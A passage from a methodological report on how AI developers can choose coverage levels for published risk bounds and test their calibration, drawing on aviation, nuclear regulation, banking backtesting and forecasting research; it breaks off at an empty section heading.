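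Aviation regulators want each type of catastrophic system failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this on the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these due to aircraft systems. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the total among them:

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

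The result is a target for an average rate and has no coverage level. An AI company that promised "aviation-level safety" would still have to say how sure it was of meeting the target.

### Deriving a level from the cost of errors

A developer could also choose a level by asking how much worse it is to understate a risk than to overstate it. Suppose the developer must publish a single figure, $q$, for a risk whose true size it doesn't know, and power companies will use it to decide how much protection to buy. If $q$ is too high, the companies waste 1 on protection for each unit of error. If $q$ is too low, they lose $k$ per unit to damage they could have prevented.

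Let $F(q)$ be the probability that the true risk is below $q$. Raising $q$ by one small unit adds a cost of 1 if the true risk is below $q$, and saves $k$ if it is above. The developer should keep raising $q$ until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

$$F(q)=k\,[1-F(q)]\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(q)=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If understating the risk is 19 times as bad as overstating it, the best figure is the one the developer is 95% ($19/20$) sure the true risk lies below. A ratio of 4 gives 80%, and a ratio of 99 gives 99%. A developer that publishes only a 95% upper bound is therefore acting as if the ratio were 19.

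Many people would say that understating the risk of a catastrophe is thousands of times worse than overstating it. A ratio of 9,999 would require a 99.99% bound, and no developer has the evidence to calculate one. The formula also assumes that each unit of error is equally bad. If underestimating by ten units is more than ten times as bad as underestimating by one, the level should be higher still.

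But overstating a risk can also do lasting harm. Blatman and colleagues argue that the World Health Organization's poor forecasts for the 2009 flu pandemic led many governments to overreact, which wasted public money and reduced public trust in the authorities and their vaccines. If a developer's bounds are always alarmingly high, people may not act when the risk really is high.

The same formula applies to a yes-or-no decision in which each kind of error does a fixed amount of harm. If wrongly releasing a model is $k$ times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the developer should release it only if the probability that the risk is above the limit is less than $1/(k+1)$, which is 5% when $k = 19$.

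### When the mean matters more than a percentile

Now suppose there is no limit, and the developer wants to know whether the benefits of releasing its model outweigh the expected harm. Release is worth $10 million to society, and a major blackout would cost $5 billion. The expected cost is $5 billion multiplied by the mean probability of a blackout, so the developer needs the mean.

Even a 95% upper bound can lead to the wrong decision about releasing a model. When the developer was 95% sure that its safety argument was sound, it put the yearly risk at 0.1% if the argument was sound and 10% if it wasn't. Its 95% upper bound is therefore 0.1%, which suggests an expected cost of at most $5 million. But its mean risk is 0.595%, which makes the expected cost about $30 million. The developer would release the model based on the bound but hold it back based on the mean.

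The mean can also exceed the 95% bound in an ordinary smooth distribution, if the distribution is wide enough. In a lognormal distribution with median $m$ and spread $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm),

$$\text{mean}=m\,e^{\sigma^2/2},\qquad \text{95th percentile}=m\,e^{1.645\sigma}$$

The mean and 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution are equal when $\sigma=3.29$. The 95th percentile is then $e^{1.645\times3.29}$, or about 224, times the median. If the ratio is any larger, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile.

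| 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Probability that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 100 | 50 | 92% |
| 224 | 224 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 6,800 | 98% |

Estimates for AI can easily be this wide. Suppose the developer's specialists are 90% sure that the yearly risk lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. A lognormal distribution with that 90% range has a median of 1 in 1,000 and a mean of about 1 in 20, so a developer that published only the median would understate the expected harm by a factor of about 50.

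However, the 5% is unreliable. The formula gives some weight to probabilities above 100%, which are impossible. Replacing them with 100% cuts the mean to about 2.5%. Over a quarter of that 2.5% comes from a 0.7% chance that a blackout is certain, which probably none of the specialists believes. The mean is the right figure for weighing costs and benefits, but when a range is this wide, the mean depends on extreme values that nobody has thought about carefully. A developer should therefore say how much of its mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, and ask its specialists whether those values are credible.

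The best summary depends on the decision:

| Decision | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Do the benefits of release outweigh the expected harm? | The mean |
| How much protection should others buy? | The $k/(k+1)$ quantile |
| Is the risk below a published limit? | The summary that the limit's authors specified or, if they didn't, an upper bound |
| How good is the developer's judgement? | A median and range for something that someone will soon measure |

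### Choosing between 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%

A higher coverage level makes a bound more cautious but harder to justify and much harder to check. The last column of the table shows how many bounds a checker would have to compare with the truth to notice that misses were twice as common as the developer had said. The numbers are for a checker who wants an 80% chance of noticing the problem and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

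| Level of the upper bound | Implied cost ratio | Bound after 1,000 clean attempts | Bounds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.6 in 1,000 | About 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 in 1,000 | About 70 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.0 in 1,000 | About 150 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 in 1,000 | About 800 |

A company that makes 30 checkable forecasts a year, such as predictions of its next model's test scores, could discover within about a year that its 80% bounds were too low. With 99% bounds, this would take more than 25 years.

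The bounds in the third column don't differ much, because they come from a simple test with a known formula. Bounds based on expert judgement can differ far more, since few people have a clear sense of what has a 1% chance of happening. Suppose an expert's median is 1 attack per century and her 90% bound is 10 per century. If her beliefs follow a lognormal curve, her 95% bound is 19 and her 99% bound is 65. If they follow a similar curve with heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, on a logarithmic scale), the bounds are 27 and 592. Both curves match her median and 90% bound exactly. The second curve's bound is about 40% higher at 95% but nine times higher at 99%, so the 99% bound depends largely on which curve the analyst chooses.

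If a bound depends entirely on a safety argument, its level also can't exceed the developer's confidence in that argument.

These considerations favour 95% for a published upper bound on a serious risk. Readers recognise this level, it implies a definite preference for caution, and it doesn't depend too heavily on the far tail, though it isn't uniquely correct. A developer can get this bound from a two-sided 90% range, which leaves out 5% at each end. The top of a two-sided 95% range is a 97.5% upper bound, so the developer should always say whether "95%" refers to a one-sided bound or a two-sided range.

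For forecasts that someone will check within months, 80% or 90% coverage is better because mistakes show up sooner. For example, a developer that has promised a limit on how often an outside team will succeed in another 1,000 attempts could give both an 80% and a 95% limit, and use the 80% limit to build a track record. A 99% limit makes sense only with plenty of directly relevant data, as when a developer measures how often a filter blocks a known type of request.

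### Caution at every step

Analysts often choose a high value for every input to be careful. Unless the inputs always rise and fall together, this overstates the upper bound, and the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a risk model multiplies four independent lognormal factors, and each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives 10,000 times the product's median, but the product's true 95th percentile is 100 times its median.

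The developer meant to give a 95% bound but gave roughly a 99.95% bound. It is acting as if understating the risk were 2,000 times as bad as overstating it, though it never decided that.

The NRC warns that a conservative model can also mask other contributors to the risk that may matter for a decision. For example, if the fictional developer assumes that attackers always get past its filters, its estimate won't change when the filters break. The developer might then spend its money on something else and leave them broken.

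It is better to use the full range for each input and choose a coverage level once, at the end. A US rule on nuclear waste disposal, reprinted by J. J. Keller (2025), requires applicants to document a probability distribution for each uncertain property of the site and draw random samples from the distribution's entire range.

The choice of statistical method can also make a bound more cautious. Blatman and colleagues analysed 21 radioactive waste objects to estimate what share of a much larger stock had more than 100 becquerels of caesium-137 per square centimetre. Using a formula that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, they were 95% confident that the share was below 45%. Assuming that the distribution had a single peak lowered the bound to 27%, and a further assumption about its tail lowered it to 23%. Only one of the 21 objects was above that level, which gives a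 simple Clopper-Pearson bound of 21%.

All four bounds are labeled "95%" and come from the same 21 objects, but the highest is more than twice the lowest. Putting an object in the high-activity category costs much more, so the choice of method could greatly change the estimated bill. A developer that publishes a 95% bound should state the method and its main assumptions next to the bound.

### A score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

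*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of how to argue that a system meets a risk threshold. An organisation accepts a risk score of up to 0.25. Testing and field data give its new AI system an estimated score of 0.18, so the organisation considers the system acceptable.

The gap between the two figures is a safety margin of the kind the EU code requires, but nobody can tell whether it is wide enough without knowing how uncertain the 0.18 is. Suppose the score is the share of test cases in which the system makes a harmful mistake. It would be 0.18 if the system made 9 mistakes in 50 cases, 18 in 100 or 36 in 200. The upper bounds are very different:

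| Test result | 80% bound | 90% bound | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mistakes in 50 cases | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 18 in 100 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 36 in 200 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | Just over 0.25 |

With 50 cases, the organisation can't be 95% sure that the true score is below the limit of 0.25. If it began with no opinion about the score, it should now think there is about a 15% chance that the score is over the limit. Under the cost rule, it should release the system only if a wrongful release is less than about six times as bad as a wrongful delay. If it had 200 cases and the same estimate of 0.18, it could pass the system at 95%.

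The organisation may have had a good reason to use the point estimate. If it wanted scores below 0.35 and set the limit at 0.25 to leave the difference as an allowance for error, then comparing the upper bound with 0.25 would count the same uncertainty twice. Whoever sets a limit should say which figure to compare with it, as the NRC does for core damage.

Developers should also set the coverage level before anyone sees the results. With 18 mistakes in 100 cases, the system passes at 90% coverage and fails at 95%, so a developer that chooses the level afterwards can usually find one that lets it release the product.

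The NRC allows more discretion than this, at least when its own staff make the decision. It calls the lines between its risk categories "intentionally blurry" and requires more detailed analysis as a result gets closer to one. An operator slightly over a line can still argue its case, such as by showing that part of its estimate was too pessimistic. The agency is stricter when operators approve changes themselves. If the result is over the limit, they can't treat the limit as met and have to send the agency more evidence to go ahead. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so they have good reason to follow the stricter version.

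Lee and colleagues also describe a real pilot in which an AI system replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%. After tests that included confidence intervals, they conclude that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one and is within a 5% limit.

If the 2.8% is a share of the 200 bids, that is five or six inconsistent cases. The 95% upper bound is then 5.2% or 5.8%, so the pilot doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. It also doesn't show that the AI system is no worse than a human reviewer. If the two sets of reviews are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on how far the AI system's rate exceeds the human rate is about 2.6 percentage points.

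Whether the AI system passes also depends on what the 5% limit applies to. Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the difference between the two arrangements but compare it with the 2.8%, the new arrangement's own rate of inconsistency. The system passes easily if the limit applies to the difference, since 2.6 is well below 5, but narrowly fails if it applies to the rate.

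## Testing stated ranges for over- and underconfidence

The simplest way to check a developer's ranges is to wait for the true values and count how many ranges contained them.

### Counting hits

Suppose the fictional developer has published 20 ranges at 90% coverage and now knows the true value for each. It should expect about 18 hits. If its ranges are calibrated and the misses are independent, the chance of at least $m$ misses in $n$ ranges is

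$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{\,n-i}$$

A developer with calibrated 90% ranges would miss six or more times out of 20 about 1% of the time, so 14 hits or fewer would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Sixteen hits would be inconclusive, because a calibrated developer would do that badly or worse 13% of the time.

The checker should set a cut-off before she sees the results. If she calls the developer overconfident at 15 hits or fewer, she will wrongly flag a calibrated developer about 4% of the time. About three times in four, she will catch a developer whose ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time, but she will usually miss one whose ranges contain it 80% of the time.

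| Number of 90% ranges | Cut-off | False alarms | Catches true coverage of 80% | Catches true coverage of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 hits or fewer | 1% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 15 hits or fewer | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 40 hits or fewer | 2% | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 84 hits or fewer | 4% | 87% | Over 99% |

Underconfidence is harder to detect with 90% ranges. A calibrated developer would get 20 hits out of 20 about 12% of the time, and it would take 29 hits in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The developer can address this by also giving a 50% range with each forecast. If 15 or more out of 20 of these ranges contain the actual outcome, they are probably too wide, since this would happen with calibrated ranges only about 2% of the time.

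Stated ranges are worth testing for both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that warning intelligence analysts only about overconfidence will mainly push them into underconfidence, which makes their assessments less useful.

These calculations hold only if the misses are independent. If all 20 ranges are for one new model's test scores, a single surprise could cause many of them to miss. With a correlation of 0.3 between misses, the 20 ranges provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, according to the formula for repeated attempts at the same task.

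Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration in some cases. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tested 90% ranges from 11 AI models, found that calibration was much worse for extremely large or small quantities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that averaging over AI agents' whole runs could hide overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A developer should therefore check calibration separately for its long-range forecasts and for its forecasts of very small rates, because these most resemble a claim about catastrophe.

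### How bank supervisors run the test

Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Each day, such a bank states a trading loss that it is 99% sure it won't exceed. Supervisors count how often losses exceeded these bounds over 250 trading days, which should be two or three times if the model is accurate.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why the committee rejected a single pass mark. If supervisors failed every bank with five or more misses, they would fail 10.8% of banks with accurate models and pass 43.9% of banks whose bounds really held 98% of the time. If they failed only banks with seven or more misses, they would pass nearly all banks with accurate models, but also 37.5% of banks whose bounds really held 97% of the time.

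The committee therefore uses three zones. Up to four misses is green. Five to nine is amber, where the bank can present more evidence about its model but has to hold more capital. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. Under the same statistical rules, a set of twenty 90% ranges would be green with up to three misses, amber with four to seven and red with eight or more.

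Two smaller rules in the committee's *Internal models approach* are also worth copying. If a bank can't calculate its bound or its result for a day, that day counts as a miss. The bank must also document and explain every miss, which would be useful for an AI developer with too few ranges to learn much from statistics.

### Scoring width as well as hits

A count of hits doesn't reward narrow ranges. The interval score, or Winkler score, does, by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 90% range from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $x$, the score is

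$$S=(u-l)+\begin{cases}20\,(l-x) & \text{if } x<l\\ 0 & \text{if } l\le x\le u\\ 20\,(x-u) & \text{if } x>u\end{cases}$$

Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the 20 becomes 10. *FinBench* (2026) uses this version to test AI systems' financial forecasts. It calls ranges that are too wide "cowardice" and narrow ranges that miss "recklessness".

Suppose the developer's honest belief about its next model's score on a 100-point test is a bell curve centred on 60, with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows what the developer should expect from four possible ranges.

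| Stated range | Chance it holds | Width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.9 to 64.1 | 59% | 8.2 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| 51.8 to 68.2 | 90% | 16.4 | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| 43.6 to 76.4 | 99.9% | 32.9 | Almost 0 | 32.9 |
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Developers get the best average score by stating the 90% range they actually believe. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but removes 20 from the penalty for missing if the true value is higher still. These effects balance on average when the true value has a 1 in 20 chance of being above the range, which is where the top of a 90% range should be.

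A one-sided 95% bound needs a different penalty, of 1 for each unit the bound is too high and 19 for each unit it is too low. These penalties reflect the relative harms that justified choosing a 95% bound.

The checker also has to choose a scale for scoring the ranges. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) recommends scoring by distance when forecasters already know the order of magnitude, as with percentages or historical dates. A safeguard's failure rate could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so the checker should score the logarithms instead. Otherwise, a bound that is too low by a factor of 100 could receive almost no penalty.

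For yes-or-no claims, such as "there is a 30% chance that this model has crossed our threshold", the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. But errors about rare events barely change the score. A developer that says 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100 does worse, on average, by only about 0.0001 per forecast than one that says 1 in 100.

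### Why catastrophes can't supply the data

Suppose ten developers each operate for five years without a catastrophe. If the true risk is 1% per developer per year, the chance of such a record is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. If it is 3%, the chance is $0.97^{50}$, or 22%. The record therefore supports 1% over 3% by a factor of only 2.8. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now be 74% sure of the lower one.

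Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 147 developer-years without a catastrophe. Distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 3 in 1,000 equally well would take about 1,500 developer-years, or 150 years for ten developers. By then the early years would provide little evidence about current risk, because the models would have changed completely.

A catastrophe also wouldn't settle whether a developer's annual risk is 1% or 3%. It would be three times as likely at 3%, so it would roughly cancel the evidence from the previous 50 developer-years without one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against a claimed risk of 1 in a million.

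### Forecasts that resolve within months

The developer can instead make forecasts about the inputs to its risk estimate, many of which someone will soon measure.

| Forecast | Known after | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outside team will succeed at most 4 times in 1,000 attempts | 3 months | Whether the developer's testers brought out what the model can do |
| An audit will find that the filters miss 0.2% to 1.5% of hacking requests | 3 months | The safeguards |
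| Reviewers will find 1,000 to 6,000 serious attempts in the first quarter's logs | 4 months | The number of attackers |
| The next model will solve 40% to 65% of the tasks | 6 months | The forecast of capability |
| A model will first complete the whole attack on the replica between June 2027 and December 2028 | Up to 2 years | How long the current safety argument will last |

A developer with 20 forecasts like these each quarter could detect serious overconfidence within a year. The forecasts of capability dates in the European code of practice would also count.

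Forecasts of test scores are the easiest to produce in bulk. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses results from two public leaderboards to calculate 95% ranges for models' scores, and nearly all of the ranges contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but two of the tests needed much wider ones. A developer could use such a method as a baseline to check whether its staff's judgement produces better ranges than statistics alone. *FinBench* similarly compares forecasts with simple rules, such as assuming that recent averages will continue.

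Date ranges need more care, because forecasts of capabilities that arrive early resolve first. Suppose a developer gives ten date ranges, and after a year two capabilities have arrived too early and two within their ranges. The other six ranges are still open and may all hold, so the miss rate so far, two out of four, may be much higher than the final rate. The checker should wait until every range in the batch has closed before judging the developer's confidence, though she can report the early misses at once.

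### Learning from near misses

The NRC has long used near misses to learn about rare nuclear accidents. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A review group had recommended the idea the year before.

A precursor is an event that could have led to severe damage to the reactor core if more things had gone wrong. NRC (1999) describes how analysts enter the failures that happened into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too. An event generally counts as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC's goal at the time was no more than one significant precursor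 a year.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how much filtering this involves. Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which were precursors. An inspection found a tenth that no operator had reported. In one precursor, the South Texas 1 reactor lost its outside power supply in July and shut down automatically. The chance of core damage was about 4 in a million.

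The program also counts periods when a safety system was not working and nothing happened. In 2024 the two Susquehanna reactors had a faulty emergency diesel generator for 96 days, and the NRC counted a precursor at each. Under a similar AI program, the filters that were off for Anthropic's contractors for eleven months would count even if nobody had misused the model. Analysts would estimate how much the missing filters raised the chance of catastrophe over those months.

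Near misses can test a stated bound directly. Suppose the fictional developer says that the rate of blackouts is below $r$ = 1 in 1,000 a year. In the first year, an attacker uses the model to get into a power company's office network, and an alert employee stops the attack before it reaches the control system. Analysts estimate that an attack which gets this far has a chance $c$ = 1 in 50 of causing a blackout. If the bound is right, near misses like this can't happen more often than

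$$\frac{r}{c}=\frac{0.001}{0.02}=0.05\text{ times a year}$$

or once in 20 years. Seeing one in the first year would have at most a 5% chance, and seeing two about 1 in 800. The developer would have good reason to withdraw its bound although no blackout had happened.

It could reply that the 1 in 50 is too high. That is easier to investigate than the yearly rate, because a red team can start from the point where the attacker was stopped and try to complete the attack. A harder problem is that analysts usually calculate $c$ with the same kind of risk model that produced the original estimate. If the model leaves out a route to disaster, they may not recognise a near miss on that route.

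Near misses also differ greatly in importance. Hunter reports 74 precursors in the US between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the risk. A simple count of AI incidents could therefore fall while the danger rose. Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. But when so few events account for most of the risk, even a doubling of the rate of serious precursors would be hard to detect.

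### Asking a second team

A second team can estimate the same risk from the same evidence without seeing the first team's answer. This can expose overconfidence even if nobody learns the true value, because two ranges that don't overlap can't both be right. If both teams' 90% ranges are calibrated, at most 20% of the pairs of ranges should fail to overlap. Suppose the teams estimate ten quantities and five of the pairs don't overlap. If both teams were calibrated and the pairs were independent, that would happen at most about 3% of the time, so at least one team is probably overconfident.

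Overlap is much weaker evidence if the teams share assumptions, so the second team should come from outside the company and choose its own risk model. People are often too hopeful about their own projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that trial leaders gave their trials an average 72% chance of finishing on time, but 13% did.

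### How far a good record carries over

A developer could be well calibrated about test scores and still be badly wrong about catastrophes. The best direct evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and skilled forecasters answered questions about both the near future and threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the first 38 questions to resolve and reports that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

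Picking out the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have changed the group's estimate of catastrophic risk much. This doesn't show that short-term accuracy is irrelevant, since nobody knows the true long-term risks. Experts and skilled forecasters were also about equally accurate in the short term, so comparing them reveals little. More questions will resolve in 2030.

A developer can be calibrated on every factor in its risk model and still get the overall risk wrong when it multiplies them, because the errors may be related. Lin and colleagues show a similar problem with AI agents, which can give calibrated probabilities for each step of a task but be wrong about the whole task.

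Readers can learn more from a developer's bad forecasting record than from a good one. If only 70% of next quarter's test results fall within a developer's 90% ranges, its range for a disaster that has never happened probably deserves even less trust. At a minimum, the developer should widen that range. If errors follow a bell curve, 90% ranges that cover only 70% of results need to be about 1.6 times as wide. Widening a risk range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 by that factor on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 390,000 to 1 in 260.

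The size of this correction is also uncertain. With 14 hits out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 46% to 88%, so the right factor could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.7. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found that adjusting analysts' probabilities afterwards could remove most of their miscalibration, but warned against basing such a correction on a small set of forecasts or borrowing one from another organisation.

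### Keeping a register

Mandel and Barnes could study 1,514 forecasts because Barnes had analysts record numerical probabilities as part of their everyday work. He directed a division of Canada's intelligence assessment service and gave its verbal probability terms fixed values, so that "very unlikely" meant 10%. The numbers appeared in internal drafts, but the finished reports contained only the words. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that intelligence organisations hardly ever track outcomes like this, partly because it takes so much time.

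Two experts from outside the division judged whether each event had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main analysis, then gave them partial scores to check that leaving them out hadn't made the analysts look much more accurate.

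An AI developer can avoid most of this trouble by settling the details when it enters a forecast. A workable register would follow these rules:

- Staff enter each forecast, with its coverage level, before anyone runs the test or sees the data.
- The entry names the source that will settle the question, the deadline, and what happens if the source is unavailable. A test that the developer cancels counts as a miss unless the judge agrees otherwise.
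- An outside judge decides every outcome and chooses some of the questions.
- The developer publishes the number of forecasts, hits, misses and open cases on a fixed date, with an explanation of each miss.
- The register says in advance how many misses will oblige the developer to widen its ranges or commission a second estimate.

The judge needs to choose some questions because a developer could otherwise fill the register with easy ones. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Almost anyone would score well on a register full of such questions.

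Some forecasts have to stay secret, such as those about an unfixed weakness in a safeguard. Mandel and Barnes were able to publish overall results for the Canadian division's forecasts, even though the forecasts themselves were secret. A developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of each secret forecast, a short code calculated from the text and a random string. When the developer later reveals the text and the string, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the forecast hasn't changed. The judge should see the secret entries from the start, and the public count should include them, so that the developer can't keep its worst misses secret.

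### Forecasts that change the outcome

A developer that has predicted few successes by an outside team could make that prediction come true by giving the team a small budget. It could also delay a model so that a capability arrives on the predicted date. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that scores designed to reward honesty can tempt forecasters to manipulate events in this way. It also describes alternative scoring rules that remove the temptation in a simple model. In practice, a developer can also let the judge set the outside team's budget and access before the forecast is made.

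Even an honest forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a filter has a 35% chance of failing its next audit if the developer forecasts no risk, and that chance falls by one percentage point for each point in the published forecast, because engineers respond to the warning. A forecast of 17.5% would be accurate, since the true chance would also be 17.5%. But the forecast with the best expected Brier score is about 28%, which lowers the true chance to about 7%. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable.

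*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. When a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast generally isn't what the forecaster believes. Special scoring rules can nearly fix this for yes-or-no questions if the forecast's influence is limited, but not for questions with more than two possible outcomes. A developer should therefore use its scores to correct its ranges and avoid tying bonuses to those scores.

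Warnings that prompt a fix also distort a team's forecasting record. If a safety team gives a 60% chance that a filter will fail, and engineers repair it in time, the estimate will look too high. The team could instead make a conditional forecast, as in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). It could say "60% if nobody changes the filter, 5% if engineers repair it", and the judge would score only the part that applied. But if engineers always act on warnings, nobody can check the 60% estimate against an outcome.

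Banks have a similar problem because they keep trading after stating the day's bound. The Basel Committee requires them to calculate two results, the actual one and the one they would have had if they had not changed their positions. It counts the misses for each and uses the larger number. An AI developer could do the same by keeping a copy of the old filter and running the audit on both versions.

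## How past ranges have held up in AI and other fields

Few AI developers keep a record of forecasts that outsiders can score, so most evidence on how well stated ranges hold up comes from other fields. Ranges in those fields have mostly been too narrow, often by a factor of two or more. Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, some too high and others too low.

### Ranges that people give from memory

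The best-known early study is Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982). Its subjects estimated ten quantities, such as US egg production in 1965, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value. Only about 33% of the ranges contained it, according to Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991). The share rose to 43% after Alpert and Raiffa told some subjects how overconfident people typically are and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"

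Block and Harper gave 100 psychology students a similar task. Half of them estimated things they had probably seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and did well. The others estimated things they hadn't, such as the area of Singapore. These students realised that they knew less and gave wider ranges, but not wide enough. The top of their average range was four times the bottom, compared with 1.8 times for the familiar items.

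The last column of the table shows how much wider the ranges needed to be if errors follow a bell curve.

| Ranges | Should contain the truth | Did contain it | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, before feedback | 50% | 33% | 1.6 times |
| Alpert and Raiffa, after feedback | 50% | 43% | 1.2 times |
| Block and Harper, familiar items, no warning | 50% | 49% | None |
| Block and Harper, unfamiliar items, no warning | 50% | 29% | 1.8 times |
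| Block and Harper, unfamiliar items, with a warning | 50% | 38% | 1.3 times |
| Tversky and Kahneman (1974) | 80% | 52% | 1.8 times |
| Typical result for 90% ranges | 90% | About 50% | 2.4 times |

The last row comes from McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv's *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. In an earlier paper with the same title, Soll and Klayman (2004) reported that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

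McKenzie and colleagues found that experts were about as overconfident as novices. They asked computing professionals and students at a Californian university about both the computing industry and the university. On their own subject, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. A developer's safety team may therefore have much better central estimates than outsiders, yet give ranges that miss the truth just as often.

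How people are asked for a range affects how often it contains the true value. A blog post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern cites a study that asked for 80% ranges in two ways. The ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the two ends in answer to separate questions.

Researchers agree less about whether to give the central estimate last. Block and Harper found that students who had to write down their own best estimate first were less overconfident. A developer could try both orders on questions with known answers and keep the one that works better for its staff.

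People's ranges can also be too wide. *Wide of the Mark* asked people about chance events whose true probabilities the researchers knew, and found that their beliefs were spread too widely. Unlike estimating the area of Singapore, this task doesn't require recalling facts, because the uncertainty comes from luck. A safety team could make both mistakes in one estimate by overestimating the role of luck in its test results and how much it knows about attackers.

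### Error bars in science

Physicists have published error bars for over a century, and their record is a fairer test of professionals with data and time than trivia questions are. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that newer, more precise results often fell outside the error bars of older ones.

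Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired up measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the two stated uncertainties combined:

$$z=\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}$$

If scientists judged their uncertainties well and errors followed a bell curve, $z$ would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and exceed 5 in fewer than one in a million.

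| Field | $z$ above 2 | $z$ above 5 | Widening needed to cover 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 5% | Under 0.0001% | None |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 1.8 times |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 1.9 times |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 times |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 3.7 times |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.6 times |

The third column should worry AI developers more than the second, because ordinary misses were three to seven times as common as they should have been, while extreme misses were tens of thousands of times as common. Anyone who uses a bell curve to stretch a well-tested 90% range to 99.99% is relying on the tails of the distribution, which scientists have estimated least accurately.

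Results disagreed most in the laboratory comparisons, where each laboratory measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or the others' results. Researchers in the other fields usually know what value to expect, which may make their results agree more than they should. Between 1935 and 1941, for example, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's. Agreement between two teams' risk estimates could be just as misleading if each team knew roughly what the other had said.

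Bailey also gives an example of an error that no one could have put in a range. For five years, physicists at the LEP particle collider near Geneva measured the mass of the Z boson without realising that local trains affected their results. Current leaking from the railway lines flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and changed its magnetic field. The physicists discovered this only after improving their monitoring.

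### Forecasts of population and energy

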